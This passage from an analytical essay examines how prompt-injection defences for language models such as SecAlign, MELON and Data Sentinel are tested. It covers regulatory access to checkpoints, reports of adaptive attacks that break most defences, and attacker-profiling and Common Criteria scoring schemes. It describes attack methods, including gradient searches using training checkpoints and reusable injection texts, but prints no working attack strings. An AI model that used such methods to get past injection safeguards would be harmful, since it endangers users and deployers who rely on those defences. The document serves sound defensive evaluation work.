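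Measure 10.1 adds a detailed description of the provider's safety mitigations, on request. The Code gives fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests as an example of a mitigation, so this description should cover safety fine-tuning in more than high-level terms. A provider might still describe in detail what the training achieved and say little about its settings.

Article 78 protects the information once it reaches the authorities. According to the European Commission's Code, recipients must respect trade secrets and other confidential business information and take adequate cybersecurity measures. *Recital 167* extends the expectation of confidentiality to everyone involved in applying the Act. A provider can therefore give its training details to the AI Office without publishing them, although each additional copy increases the risk of theft.

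### Independent evaluators

The most technical access in the Code goes to the people who test the model. Appendix 3.4 requires the provider to give evaluation teams adequate access, which may include:

- activations, the intermediate values that the model computes while it processes an input
- gradients, which show how small changes would affect the output
- logits, the raw scores from which the model chooses its next fragment of text
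- the model's written reasoning, and "other technical details"
- the version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as one trained to be helpful without learning to refuse

The teams should also receive relevant training data, past test results and the system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before a conversation starts). The Future of Life Institute's text suggests that 20 business days or more is enough time for most evaluations. External evaluators get the same treatment if they have suitable security and agree to protect confidential information. The provider can't store or analyse the inputs and outputs of the evaluators' tests without permission, which stops it from secretly training the model to resist their attacks.

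An evaluator with access to gradients could run the standard attack on SecAlign. The version with the fewest mitigations would also help, because it may resemble the model before its defensive training. But the attack that Yang and colleagues used depends on copies of the model saved during the defensive training, which the appendix doesn't mention. A version without safeguards may also come from a separate training run rather than an earlier stage of the released model.

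Evaluators could argue that checkpoints count as "other technical details". All this access is qualified by "as appropriate", which the Code's glossary defines in terms of what is suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. An evaluator could therefore argue for access to checkpoints if they would reveal failures that other tests miss. The provider can cite the Code's instruction to consider the security risks of deeper access.

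Whatever the provider decides, its Model Report must describe the access and resources that internal and external evaluators had. The AI Office can therefore find out whether anyone who tested the model had access to its training history.

### Developers who build on the model

Downstream developers receive much less. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XII* lists what a model's provider must give them, including the model's intended tasks, its architecture and number of parameters, and the technical means of integrating it. On training, they get only information about the data, such as its type, its origin and how the provider curated it. The European Commission's form marks the training process and the reasons behind it as information for the AI Office and national authorities, but not for downstream developers.

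A hiring company that uses another company's language model to read CVs isn't entitled under Annex XII to know whether the model went through a training stage like SecAlign's. A national authority examining the hiring system can ask the AI Office to obtain the description of the training stages from the model's provider, so the authority may know more about the model than the hiring company does. The form has no column for notified bodies, so a notified body assessing a biometric system built on another company's model would depend largely on what the system's provider could get from its supplier.

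The Code lets downstream developers ask the provider for more information if they need it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to comply with the Act. The provider should normally answer within 14 days. The hiring company could reasonably ask which prompt-injection attacks the provider tried and whether those tests used checkpoints.

The provider may still refuse to reveal trade secrets. Margoni and King (2026) explain in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* that EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder takes reasonable steps to protect it. They think these criteria fit structured, bounded know-how better than large collections of data from public sources. By that reasoning, a training recipe has a stronger claim to trade secret protection than a list of websites.

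Margoni and King also argue that providers shouldn't be able to decide for themselves what is secret. They draw on *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, a data protection case in which the EU's Court of Justice rejected blanket claims of trade secrecy and required an authority to weigh the interests case by case. This reasoning could plausibly extend to the AI Act, but the case concerned people's rights over their personal data, and a supplier could argue that a hiring company's interest in a training recipe is purely commercial.

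### The public

Article 53 requires providers to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) supplies the format. The Commission says elsewhere that the summary is meant to help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights. The Act's recitals call for a summary that is comprehensive without being technically detailed. It should identify the main data collections but doesn't need to explain how the provider processed them or the order in which training took place. Margoni and King criticise the template for leaving too many choices to providers, and doubt that outsiders will be able to verify the results.

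The Code also requires providers to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and Model Reports, but only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Providers can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. The published version must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards in place, but Measure 10.2 doesn't list the training method among the required contents.

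American states have added their own duties. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report for each new frontier model. The report covers matters such as intended uses and the results of risk assessments, but need not include the training recipe. Developers may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

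Another Californian law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data sets, and it counts fine-tuning as training. It exempts certain systems, such as those whose only purpose is security and those made for national defence, but has no general exception for trade secrets. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, follows SB 53 closely and also allows redactions.

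### What companies publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines voluntary disclosure. The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers gathered public information on the other six, with some help from AI agents. Twenty indicators concern training data, including its main sources, how the company processed it and whether outsiders could replicate it. Nine more concern computing.

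The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The topics on which companies disclosed least included training data, training computation, how people use the models, and the models' effects. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, xAI and Midjourney shared no information about the data they used to build their models. Some companies have also stopped publishing information they used to disclose. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training computation in 2024 but not in 2025.

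The average score had been 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023, but part of the latest fall may come from changes in the scoring. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) updated its indicators, made several harder to satisfy, and added companies it hadn't scored before, including two of those near the bottom. Among companies scored in both 2024 and 2025, Amazon lost 2 points and Google 6, while Meta lost 29 and Mistral 37.

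Companies that let anyone download their models don't necessarily explain how they made those models. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, which is below the average for all 13 companies. These scores cover far more than training, so they don't directly measure how much of its training recipe each company has published. But they suggest that an attacker who has downloaded a model's parameters may still know little about the training stages that produced them.

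Wan and colleagues finalised their scores before October 2025, when the EU's duties for general-purpose models had been in force for about two months. The scores also measure what companies tell the public, so a company could score poorly and still give the AI Office everything the office asks for.

### Checkpoints and exact settings

| Audience | Training stages and methods | Training data | Access to the model |
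|---|---|---|---|
| Notified body | Description under Annex IV | Full access where relevant and necessary | Parameters as a last resort, on a reasoned request |
| AI Office | Form on request, and a high-level account in the Model Report | Descriptions and amounts | No routine access under the form or Model Report |
| National authorities | Form, through the AI Office | Descriptions, with coarser figures | Source code of high-risk systems, under strict conditions |
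| Independent evaluators under the Code | "Other technical details", as appropriate | Relevant data, as appropriate | Gradients, activations and the least restricted version, as appropriate |
| Downstream developers | No specific duty | Type, origin and curation | Whatever the provider offers customers |
| Public | No specific duty in the EU rules | Summary of content | Whatever the provider releases |

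None of these audiences has an express right to checkpoints or to the exact settings of a training run. A notified body, the AI Office or an evaluator might obtain them under broader wording, but would first have to know that they mattered. A general description of the training helps because it shows which stages might have left useful checkpoints.

Disclosing checkpoints also depends on the provider having kept them. The documentation duties don't require this, and the Code's security duties for a model end once the provider has securely deleted the model's parameters. Deletion is a sensible precaution against theft, but if a provider deletes the checkpoints from a defensive stage, an assessor who wants to try the attack later will need the provider to run that stage again. That takes the original data and settings, and because training usually involves some randomness, the new checkpoints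 may differ from the old ones.

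## The case for testing against an attacker who knows the training recipe

An assessor has little reason to ask for old checkpoints unless a security test ought to use them. A long-standing school of thought in computer security holds that one should assume the attacker already knows how the system works, however carefully the owner has guarded that information. When a defence consists of training, as SecAlign does, this means assuming that the attacker knows how the developer trained the model, which implies that the test should use old checkpoints.

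### The design and the key

The rule comes from the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who in 1883 set out six requirements for a cipher that an army could use by telegraph. The second was that the system should not need secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The third required, among other things, that users could change the key, the small piece of secret information needed to read the messages, whenever they liked. Gantmann and Akhawe observe in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people often forget this condition. It makes the second requirement reasonable, because an army that loses a copy of its cipher can change the key and carry on, but can't quickly invent a new cipher and teach it to every officer.

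Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), made the idea a general principle for computers, which they called open design. In the passage Shostack quotes in *Friday Star Wars*, they argue that protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard, rather than on attackers not knowing the design. Many reviewers can then examine the design without weakening the protection, and a sceptical user can check it before relying on it.

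Neither principle requires developers to publish anything, including a training recipe. Petitcolas, whose website hosts Kerckhoffs's article, notes that designers have to treat the method as public only while they are creating it. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), which applies the idea to AI, distinguishes relying on secrecy as the main protection, which Kerckhoffs warned against, from using it as one measure among many.

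### What the key would be in a language model

Carlini and colleagues accept that a defence may keep a small amount of information secret, but they expect its developer to justify doing so. The secret should be easy to replace if it leaks, and an attacker should not be able to work it out by querying the system. Random numbers that the system draws afresh for each input meet both conditions, but a fixed set of numbers added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can find it by comparing the outputs with the expected ones.

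A language model has no obvious equivalent of a key. The developer can replace the parameters only by training again, and they aren't secret if anybody can download the model. The recipe is no easier to replace. If an employee takes it to a competitor, the developer has to devise a different way of training the model, run it, and persuade customers to switch. Checkpoints are slightly more like a key, because the developer can delete them. But someone with the recipe can make similar ones, and Yang and colleagues built usable substitutes from two published models without any saved checkpoints.

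Some defences do contain something like a key. Data Sentinel and MELON detect prompt injections using hidden text that the attacker isn't meant to know, and a developer could change that text fairly easily. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked both in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Their attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time without using any knowledge of the defence, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew the published method and its code. Their attacks on Data Sentinel succeeded every time. A good cipher keeps out attackers who lack the key, so MELON's hidden text did not provide the kind of protection Kerckhoffs had in mind.

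The analogy with ciphers is imperfect because a language model has no key. A cipher without a key is useless once the enemy learns the method, but an attacker who knows everything about a language model still needs an input that works. If no such input exists, the knowledge doesn't help. But nobody can currently prove that a large language model has no such inputs. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that most methods for proving robustness either failed to scale to large datasets or needed far more computation, and that the size of language models makes both problems worse.

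The analogy with ciphers therefore gives a developer good reason not to count a secret it can't replace, such as the recipe, as protection, but little reason to expect that a well-designed model will survive full disclosure as a well-designed cipher does.

### Why the attacker should adapt

Carlini and colleagues argue that it is unreasonable to assume a developer can keep a defence's algorithm secret, even when the attacker can't see the model's parameters. They recommend testing with adaptive attackers, who design their attack around the particular defence. They wrote mainly about image classifiers, but their argument applies to any defence that a developer tests by attacking it.

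They reason that a developer who calls a model robust is claiming that no attack within the threat model works, and can support this claim only by trying hard to disprove it. Running well-known attacks isn't enough, because researchers tuned those attacks against earlier defences. If one fails against a new defence, the defence may be strong, or the attack may not suit it. For example, some defences for image classifiers distort the gradients that standard attacks follow. The attacks then fail, although just as many harmful inputs exist as before, and an attacker who knows about the distortion can find them another way. SecAlign's results fit this pattern, since the standard search usually stalled even though working attacks existed.

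For the same reason, Carlini and colleagues see no justification for a threat model in which the attacker is unaware of the defence. They consider resisting such an attacker the bare minimum, which does not show whether a defence will withstand later attacks. Carlini had used this kind of attacker in earlier work to show that some defences failed even against it, but in the 2019 paper he and his colleagues ask researchers not to cite that work to justify using this threat model.

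The paper calls for full knowledge of the system and the defence, but it doesn't mention checkpoints or say that every tester needs the training recipe. Including the recipe is a natural extension when the defence is itself a stage of training. The paper also argues that the right test depends on its purpose. A developer that wants to stop spammers from fooling a filter they can't inspect needs a different test from one that wants to know the worst a self-driving car's vision system could do. The paper also asks attackers to respect the threat model that a defence states. An attack outside that model may be valuable research, but it doesn't break the defence. If a provider claims only that its model resists outsiders who have no checkpoints, an attack that uses checkpoints doesn't refute the claim.

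### The record of broken defences

The case for adaptive testing rests in large part on how many defences failed once somebody tested them properly. In 2018 Anish Athalye and colleagues examined defences for image classifiers that had appeared at a leading machine-learning conference. According to Carlini and colleagues, rebuilding the defences took five times as long as evaluating their security. Schwinn and colleagues write that a few principles of careful testing from this and related work were enough to break most defences. Citing a 2020 paper by Florian Tramèr and colleagues, they add that most new defences without a mathematical guarantee eventually proved flawed, often under standard attacks that already existed when the defence came out.

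This complicates the lesson, because if standard attacks were often enough to break the defences, many of the original testers failed through lack of effort or skill rather than lack of special knowledge of the model. Developers who test their own defences have an incentive to stop early.

The pattern has continued with language models. Nasr and colleagues, whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In their original evaluations, most of the defences had attack success rates near zero. The team adapted its attacks to each defence, used a lot of computing power and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them.

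| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Training against known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% for MetaSecAlign, 100% for the other two |
| Filters on inputs or outputs | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% for PIGuard, above 90% for the others |
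| Hidden text | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 76% or 95% for MELON |

In the earlier tests, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of the attacks in a fixed collection. MetaSecAlign, a later version of SecAlign that Meta released, had a reported rate of 2% on the same collection, but the adaptive attack raised it to 96%.

Nasr and colleagues also held a public competition with more than 500 participants. The participants had limited information about the systems, but in a selected set of cases they collectively succeeded every time, while an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time. The researchers still recommend that companies give human testers the details of every defence in place.

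These results strongly support testing against attackers who adapt and persist, but they give weaker support for testing against attackers who know the training recipe. The attack on MetaSecAlign reached 96% without any checkpoints. The paper compares success with and without full knowledge of how the defence works only for MELON, where the attacker without that knowledge already succeeded most of the time. A persistent enough tester may therefore not need the recipe, but few testers have that much persistence, or several hundred volunteers, and the recipe may help them find the same weaknesses with less effort.

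### The informed attacker as a measuring tool

Yang and colleagues at Imperial College London make this reply in detail. They propose that developers use the checkpoints before release to find out whether the finished model has weaknesses. They accept that real attackers won't have the checkpoints, and their argument doesn't depend on the recipe leaking.

The argument is that finding an attack takes more access than using it. The tester needs the checkpoints to find a piece of text that makes the defended model obey a planted instruction. That text then works on the finished model, and anyone who can put it in front of the model can use it. Yang and colleagues also searched for single texts that work with many different prompts, because an attacker who plants an instruction usually can't see the rest of what the model will read.

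Developers should search hard for weaknesses before release because they can't predict the next attack. Many people are searching an enormous space of possible texts, and some of them will be ingenious. If developers wait for an attack to appear, attackers may exploit a weakness long before anybody reports it. Fixes also take time, and they may never reach companies that have fine-tuned and deployed their own copies of an open model. Giving the tester the training recipe partly makes up for developers' inability to predict attacks, because the tester can then find weaknesses that a cleverer attacker might otherwise discover after release.

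Yang and colleagues point out that cryptography and differential privacy already work this way. Differential privacy limits what published statistics or a trained model can reveal about any one person, and its guarantee holds however much outside information an adversary has. They argue by analogy that a defence deserves confidence if it survives an unusually strong attacker, and is fragile if it works only while the attacker lacks some piece of knowledge.

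The argument is more convincing when a model fails the audit than when it passes. A text that breaks the finished model proves that the weakness exists, but an audit with checkpoints is a search that may miss something. As Nasr and colleagues put it, the most that testing can do for a defence is fail to prove that it is broken. Differential privacy, by contrast, comes with a proof that covers every adversary who meets its assumptions. The audit also suits only defences that consist of fine-tuning, since a rule about which files an AI agent may open, for example, has no checkpoints.

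It also matters whether real attackers could reach the weaknesses an audit finds. Yang and colleagues report that some of their texts also worked on a separately released model, and that other researchers, including Nasr and colleagues, have since broken the same defences with more realistic attacks. This is only weak support for the audit, because Nasr and colleagues broke every defence they tested, so an audit that rejected every defence would have predicted their results just as well. A better check would be to test whether a defence that passes the audit also withstands determined attackers who don't have checkpoints.

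The audit is compatible with the rule that attackers should respect a defence's threat model, as long as nobody misreports the result. A failure shows only that the provider's claim about outsiders depends on outsiders not finding attacks that are known to exist. An assessor would want to know that before accepting the claim.

### A test that almost everything fails

If nearly every product fails, an assessor can't use the test to choose between them, and a regulator that insisted on a pass might have nothing to approve. Nasr and colleagues warn against using their results to rank defences, because they mostly followed each defence's original test set-up and the figures may not be comparable. Schwinn and colleagues add that adaptive tests of language models take a lot of human effort. They also say that attackers with no limits on what they may change can usually get past any defence, so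 tests with such attackers are better for checking the test itself than for modelling a realistic threat.

One reply is that uniform failure is still informative, because an assessor who knows that training alone has repeatedly failed can ask what else protects the system. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a similar test for newer defences such as CaMeL and Progent, which control an AI agent's actions from outside the model. The attacker knows the policy that the defence enforces. If attacks almost never succeed, the newer defences are meaningfully stronger than the older ones. If attacks often succeed, the low attack success rates that developers have reported did not measure security.

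A more practical reply is to report a success rate for each level of knowledge, in place of a single pass or fail. Take $S(K)$ to be the highest success rate that an attacker with knowledge $K$ could achieve with a given amount of effort. Extra knowledge can't reduce it, because the attacker is free to ignore what they know. So if $K'$ contains everything in $K$ and more,

$$S(K) \le S(K')$$

A real test finds only a lower bound on each of these values. If the measured rate falls as the attacker learns more, the better-informed tester must have searched badly. Carlini and colleagues recommend similar checks, such as confirming that attacks on a substitute model succeed less often than attacks with full access to the real one.

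Reporting results for each level of attacker knowledge preserves differences that a single grade would hide. MELON and SecAlign both fail badly against the best-informed attacker. A less informed attacker still succeeded most of the time against MELON but seldom against SecAlign. The tests were too different to show that SecAlign is the better product, but they do show that its low attack success rate depended much more on what the attacker didn't know. A low rate can also go out of date quickly, because a better attack may raise it without anybody leaking anything, as the later result against MetaSecAlign suggests.

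*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) offers another way to grade defences that all eventually fail, by measuring how much computation an attacker needs to break each one. The idea comes from conventional security, which aims in practice to make an attack require more resources than likely attackers have. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set this measure aside. They assume ample computing power and test only whether a defence works, reasoning that anything a cluster of processors can break in a day is not nearly as secure as a cipher. But an assessor deciding whether to approve a hiring system might reasonably care whether an attack takes an applicant five minutes or a professional several weeks. A report could state how much computation and time a successful attack takes at each level of attacker knowledge.

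### Effort spent on unlikely attacks

Another worry is that a long search for attacks that nobody is likely to make will leave less time to test ordinary ones. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) makes a good case for testing against an ordinary attacker. It tests defences against public jailbreak prompts, used by an attacker who doesn't know which defence is in place. It argues that how a defence would do against adaptive attackers doesn't excuse failing this test. Carlini and colleagues would agree that a defence has to pass such a test, although they think passing it proves very little.

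A developer can therefore run the two kinds of test in sequence, starting with attacks that anybody could copy from the internet and bringing in the informed attacker only if the defence survives. At present, the second test seems to be the neglected one. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds that most security evaluations of AI agents still use a fixed attack strategy, though real attackers adjust to what they see.

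The worry is stronger when people act on the results. A buyer who learned only that a filter had failed against an expert might remove it. Nasr and colleagues think that would be a mistake, because filters are easy to install and still stop some unsophisticated attacks. A developer might also respond to a failed test by making its system so strict that it blocks legitimate requests. The survey gives the example of a defence that stops 95% of attacks but wrongly flags 40% of normal behaviour, which would make it impractical. A test report should therefore include the false-positive rate as well.

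Yang and colleagues say their audit needs about as much computation as a standard evaluation, because training already produces the checkpoints. They worked with models of roughly 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and short fine-tuning stages, so the comparison may not hold for a frontier model with a long and complicated training history. Human testing on the scale of Nasr and colleagues' competition would cost far more, and a small company could reasonably spend its money on ordinary attacks first.

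## The case for testing against the attacker a developer can expect

A small company may have a reason besides saving money to test ordinary attacks first. On another view of security testing, these are the right attacks to try because a test should resemble what will actually happen to the product. On this view, a tester should have the checkpoints from a defensive training stage only if real attackers could plausibly get them.

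One argument for this view is that testing time is scarce, which established certification schemes take into account. iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) describes a European standard, EN 17640, under which evaluators plan their work to fit a set time. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, expects attack testing of a new smartcard chip to take one person about three months (*Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices*, 2025).

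The law also gives this view some support, since Article 15(5) allows for a different attacker in each use. A border system might have to withstand a foreign intelligence service, but requiring the same of a hiring system would cost the company a great deal and do little for applicants.

A realistic test also gives buyers information they need. A recruiter deciding whether to reread every CV wants to know how often a doctored one will fool the model, not just whether some text could. If applicants have no checkpoints and can do no better than the standard attack, SecAlign's 6% is a better estimate of that rate than 96%. But they may well be able to do better. Nasr and colleagues reached 96% without checkpoints against a later version of the defence, so a developer can badly underestimate attackers who know nothing about the training.

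### What outsiders can reach in practice

To find evidence of what attackers can do, Grosse and colleagues compared the attackers in research papers with practitioners' accounts of their own systems. Between April and July 2023, 271 people who worked directly with AI models or data filled in an anonymous 43-item questionnaire, and 201 answered every question. About half had models in production. The researchers asked whether outsiders could reach the training data, inspect the model, send it inputs or read its outputs. They then compared the answers with the requirements of six well-studied attacks: poisoning, backdoors (which make a model misbehave when it meets a chosen trigger), evasion, copying a model by querying it, and two ways of extracting facts about the training data.

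Each attack was possible against some of the systems, but attackers in research papers usually had more access than outsiders had in practice. About 33% of the practitioners let outsiders only send inputs and read outputs, and 25% gave them no access. Only 4.1% reported enough access for a white-box evasion attack, compared with 34.6% for a black-box one.

The numbers in the papers also differed from those practitioners reported. Of 11 papers on black-box evasion, 8 described attacks that needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but fewer than 5% of practitioners reported a limit in that range. About 16% allowed fewer than 100 queries, and about 16% set no limit. In 13 of 16 papers on poisoning, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, while the practitioners' systems tended to take either none or a large share of their data from public sources.

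These figures suggest that most outsiders lack the access needed for even a standard white-box attack, let alone one that uses checkpoints. Grosse and colleagues also conclude that the words "where appropriate" in Article 15 are crucial, because not every attack applies to every system.

The survey gives no estimate of how often an outsider could learn a training recipe, because Grosse and colleagues report no figures on access to training methods or checkpoints. They didn't send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, which might have excluded the hiring company with its bought-in model. Participants could describe only the access they knew about, and an intruder might find more. Nearly half of the participants fine-tuned models from other suppliers, and outsiders may know a good deal about how the suppliers trained those models. There doesn't seem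 to be a follow-up survey, although companies' use of language models has changed a great deal since 2023.

Grosse and colleagues also warn assessors not to rely on settings that a company can easily change, such as a limit on queries. If a provider tested its model only against an attacker limited to 50 queries and later removed the limit, the test would no longer provide much evidence about the model's security.

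### Describing the attacker before the test

A developer that expects a particular attacker should be able to describe them. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, examined the safety policies of twelve frontier developers and found that their descriptions of attackers varied widely. The AI company Magic was unusually specific. One of its scenarios describes an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. Other companies used labels such as "well-resourced" without defining them, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attackers for the risks Zhang considered. Without a description, it is hard to judge whether a test should allow five attempts or a hundred.

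In a proposal that began as a master's project, Zhang describes attackers by six attributes, each with four or five tiers. The proposal covers the misuse of models for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It is aimed mainly at developers whose models anyone can download, because those developers can't withdraw a model after release.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
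|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Writes prompts in an existing interface | Achieves things the field thought impossible |
| Prior domain knowledge | Knows nothing relevant about, say, biology | Has intuitive mastery and can innovate |
| Organisational capacity | One person, or up to four who share all the work | An institution with 100 or more members |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large facilities that can operate for long periods |
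| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | $10 million or more |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Six months or more |

The profile should then shape the test. One of Zhang's examples is a lone extremist with graduate training in microbiology, access to a university laboratory and several months, but less than $1,000. This person already has most of the relevant knowledge, so Zhang suggests using expert participants to test whether the model helps with planning. The other example is a criminal group of five with more money and technical skill but little knowledge of its target. For this group, the test should measure whether the model speeds up the group's research. Labelling both attackers "moderately capable" would hide the fact that they need different tests.

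Even in these examples, two assessors could easily produce different profiles from the same description. Zhang says the microbiologist has little experience beyond consumer AI interfaces, which seems to fit the lowest tier of technical sophistication, but places the microbiologist in the second tier, which is for people who run their own models.

None of the six attributes covers knowledge of the training recipe. Domain knowledge concerns fields such as biology and hacking, and technical sophistication concerns whether an attacker can fine-tune a model, not whether they know how its developer trained it. The nearest match is the second tier of infrastructure, which includes an insider's position and access to proprietary code. A developer could complete the profile without saying whether the attacker has checkpoints. Zhang designed the taxonomy to let others add attributes, and knowledge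 of the training recipe would be an obvious addition.

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, had already graded attackers for a narrower purpose, the theft of model parameters. As Zhang summarises them, its five levels of operational capacity are:

1. amateur attempts
2. opportunistic efforts by professionals
3. cybercrime syndicates and insiders
4. standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions
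5. top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions

RAND's level 2 attacker is one person with security skills, a few weeks, up to $10,000 and their own equipment. The Code of Practice's EUR 1 million attacker would probably fall around level 3. RAND combines headcount, knowledge, infrastructure, money and time in a single grade, which is simpler than Zhang's profile but can't describe someone with a lot of time and very little money.

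RAND's levels describe who might steal a checkpoint, but a different person may end up using it. Google DeepMind's safety framework, which Zhang quotes, says that the people a model would help most with a weapon are unlikely to have a level 3 group's ability to steal it. The levels can still help a developer decide what a tester should know. If a developer's security would stop a lone professional but not a crime syndicate, the developer should expect that a syndicate could get the checkpoints, and should test the model using those checkpoints. It should also consider whether the syndicate would sell what it found.

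### How the Common Criteria score inside knowledge

Evaluators can treat the attacker's knowledge of the recipe as a matter of degree. The Common Criteria, an international framework for certifying the security of IT products, count the inside knowledge an attack requires as part of its difficulty. Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022) sets out the evaluation method, and Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *CC Errata and Interpretation* (2024) confirms that the version in the international standard ISO/IEC 18045 has the same content.

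For each vulnerability, the evaluator assigns points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment an attacker would need. The total is the attack potential required for the attack. FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, guidance from Sweden's defence procurement agency, lists the bands of attack potential as Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High and Beyond High.

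The bands determine whether a product passes. At the lowest level of assessment, a product fails if somebody with less than Enhanced-Basic attack potential could exploit a vulnerability in it. The evaluator isn't expected to look for harder attacks but reports any they find as "residual vulnerabilities", which don't cause a failure. Higher levels work the same way with stronger attackers.

Suppose an expert who knows the training recipe can find a text that defeats a defence like SecAlign's. The work takes up to a month (4 points) and requires an expert (6), easy access to the model (1) and specialised equipment (4), perhaps a cluster of processors. Before counting knowledge of the recipe, the total is

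$$4 + 6 + 1 + 4 = 15$$

The rest of the score depends on how closely the developer guards the recipe.

| Status of the recipe | Points | Total | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 0 | 15 | Moderate |
| Restricted, for example shared with partners under a confidentiality agreement | 3 | 18 | Moderate |
| Sensitive, known only to particular teams at the developer | 7 | 22 | High |
| Critical, known only to those who strictly need it | 11 | 26 | Beyond High |

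GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices, gives the same range for knowledge, from 0 for public information to 11 for critical information. The other values follow the method's long-standing general scale. A real evaluation would have to check them against later corrections, such as those in the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Errata / Interpretation for CC:2022* (2025). An AI scheme might well need different values, as smartcards did.

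Publishing a sensitive recipe would therefore lower the total from 22 to 15 without any change to the model. In an assessment that required resistance to attackers with Moderate potential, the product would pass before publication and fail afterwards. The score measures how hard the attack is, so it should fall when publication makes the attack easier, even if that might seem to punish openness. Common Criteria similarly notes that public information can substantially increase what a given attacker can do. A follower of Kerckhoffs would object that the developer gets 7 points for a secret it can't replace. If an employee leaks the recipe the day after certification, the certificate overstates the product's resistance from then on.

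In the smartcard scheme, ENISA bases the classification on how well the developer protects the information, so developers can't claim these points merely by calling a recipe secret. Sensitive information must stay within particular teams, on evaluated secure systems, and evaluators have to audit the site. Sharing it with authorised laboratories and certification bodies doesn't lower the score, because their authorisation covers their ability to protect it. An AI scheme that adopted this rule could let a notified body use the recipe in its tests without lowering the provider's score.

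The points also count only if the easiest attack needs the recipe, because ENISA asks evaluators to rate the minimum attack path. Suppose a different attack needs no inside knowledge but takes an expert two months, which scores 7 for time and 18 in total. The product is then in the Moderate band even if the recipe stays secret, and secrecy adds 3 points rather than 7. The results of Nasr and colleagues suggest that such attacks are common. An evaluator who searched only with the recipe could miss them and rate the product too highly.

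### An attack that one person finds and others repeat

The general method gives each attack a single score, but smartcard evaluators score the effort of finding an attack (identification) separately from the effort of repeating it (exploitation). The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), on which ENISA's version draws, gives the example of an attack whose script has been published online. A bank that issues cards needs to know both how hard the attack was to invent and how hard it will be to repeat many times.

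ENISA assumes that whoever finds an attack writes step-by-step instructions and someone else follows them. The second attacker may need less skill and time, and seldom needs secret information, because the instructions already include the useful parts. ENISA calls this a worst case and points out that rival criminal groups may not share a profitable method.

The smartcard values give quite different results for the attack on the language model depending on whether the attacker can reuse the resulting text. In the table below, an attacker who can't reuse it has to repeat the expert's work for each target, while one who can needs only an ordinary computer.

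| Factor | Finding the attack | Repeating all the work | Reusing the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Expertise | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Knowledge of a sensitive recipe | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Access to samples | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 14 | 2 |

ENISA adds the scores for finding and repeating the attack, so it scores 29 if every attacker has to redo the work and 17 if they can copy the text. Being able to copy the text therefore lowers the score by 12 points, while publishing the recipe would lower it by only 4. The totals of 29 and 17 aren't comparable with the 22 and 15 on the general scale, because smartcards have their own bands.

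ENISA also has a rule for secrets that many products share. If somebody extracts a master key common to all the cards, evaluators should generally award no points for exploitation, because the attack instructions can include the key. A text that works on every copy of a model is similar, although the developer didn't put it there. Once somebody has found it, everyone who uses that model is vulnerable.

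This makes it harder to say which attacker a developer should expect. Most people who attack a hiring system will be applicants with no special skill, so a test based on them might include only instructions that an ordinary person could write. But a researcher may publish a text that works, or a business may sell doctored CVs. A realistic test should therefore include a capable person who finds the attack and an ordinary applicant who repeats it. Whether the person finding the attack should have the training recipe depends on whether at least one capable person could get it, not on what the average applicant knows.

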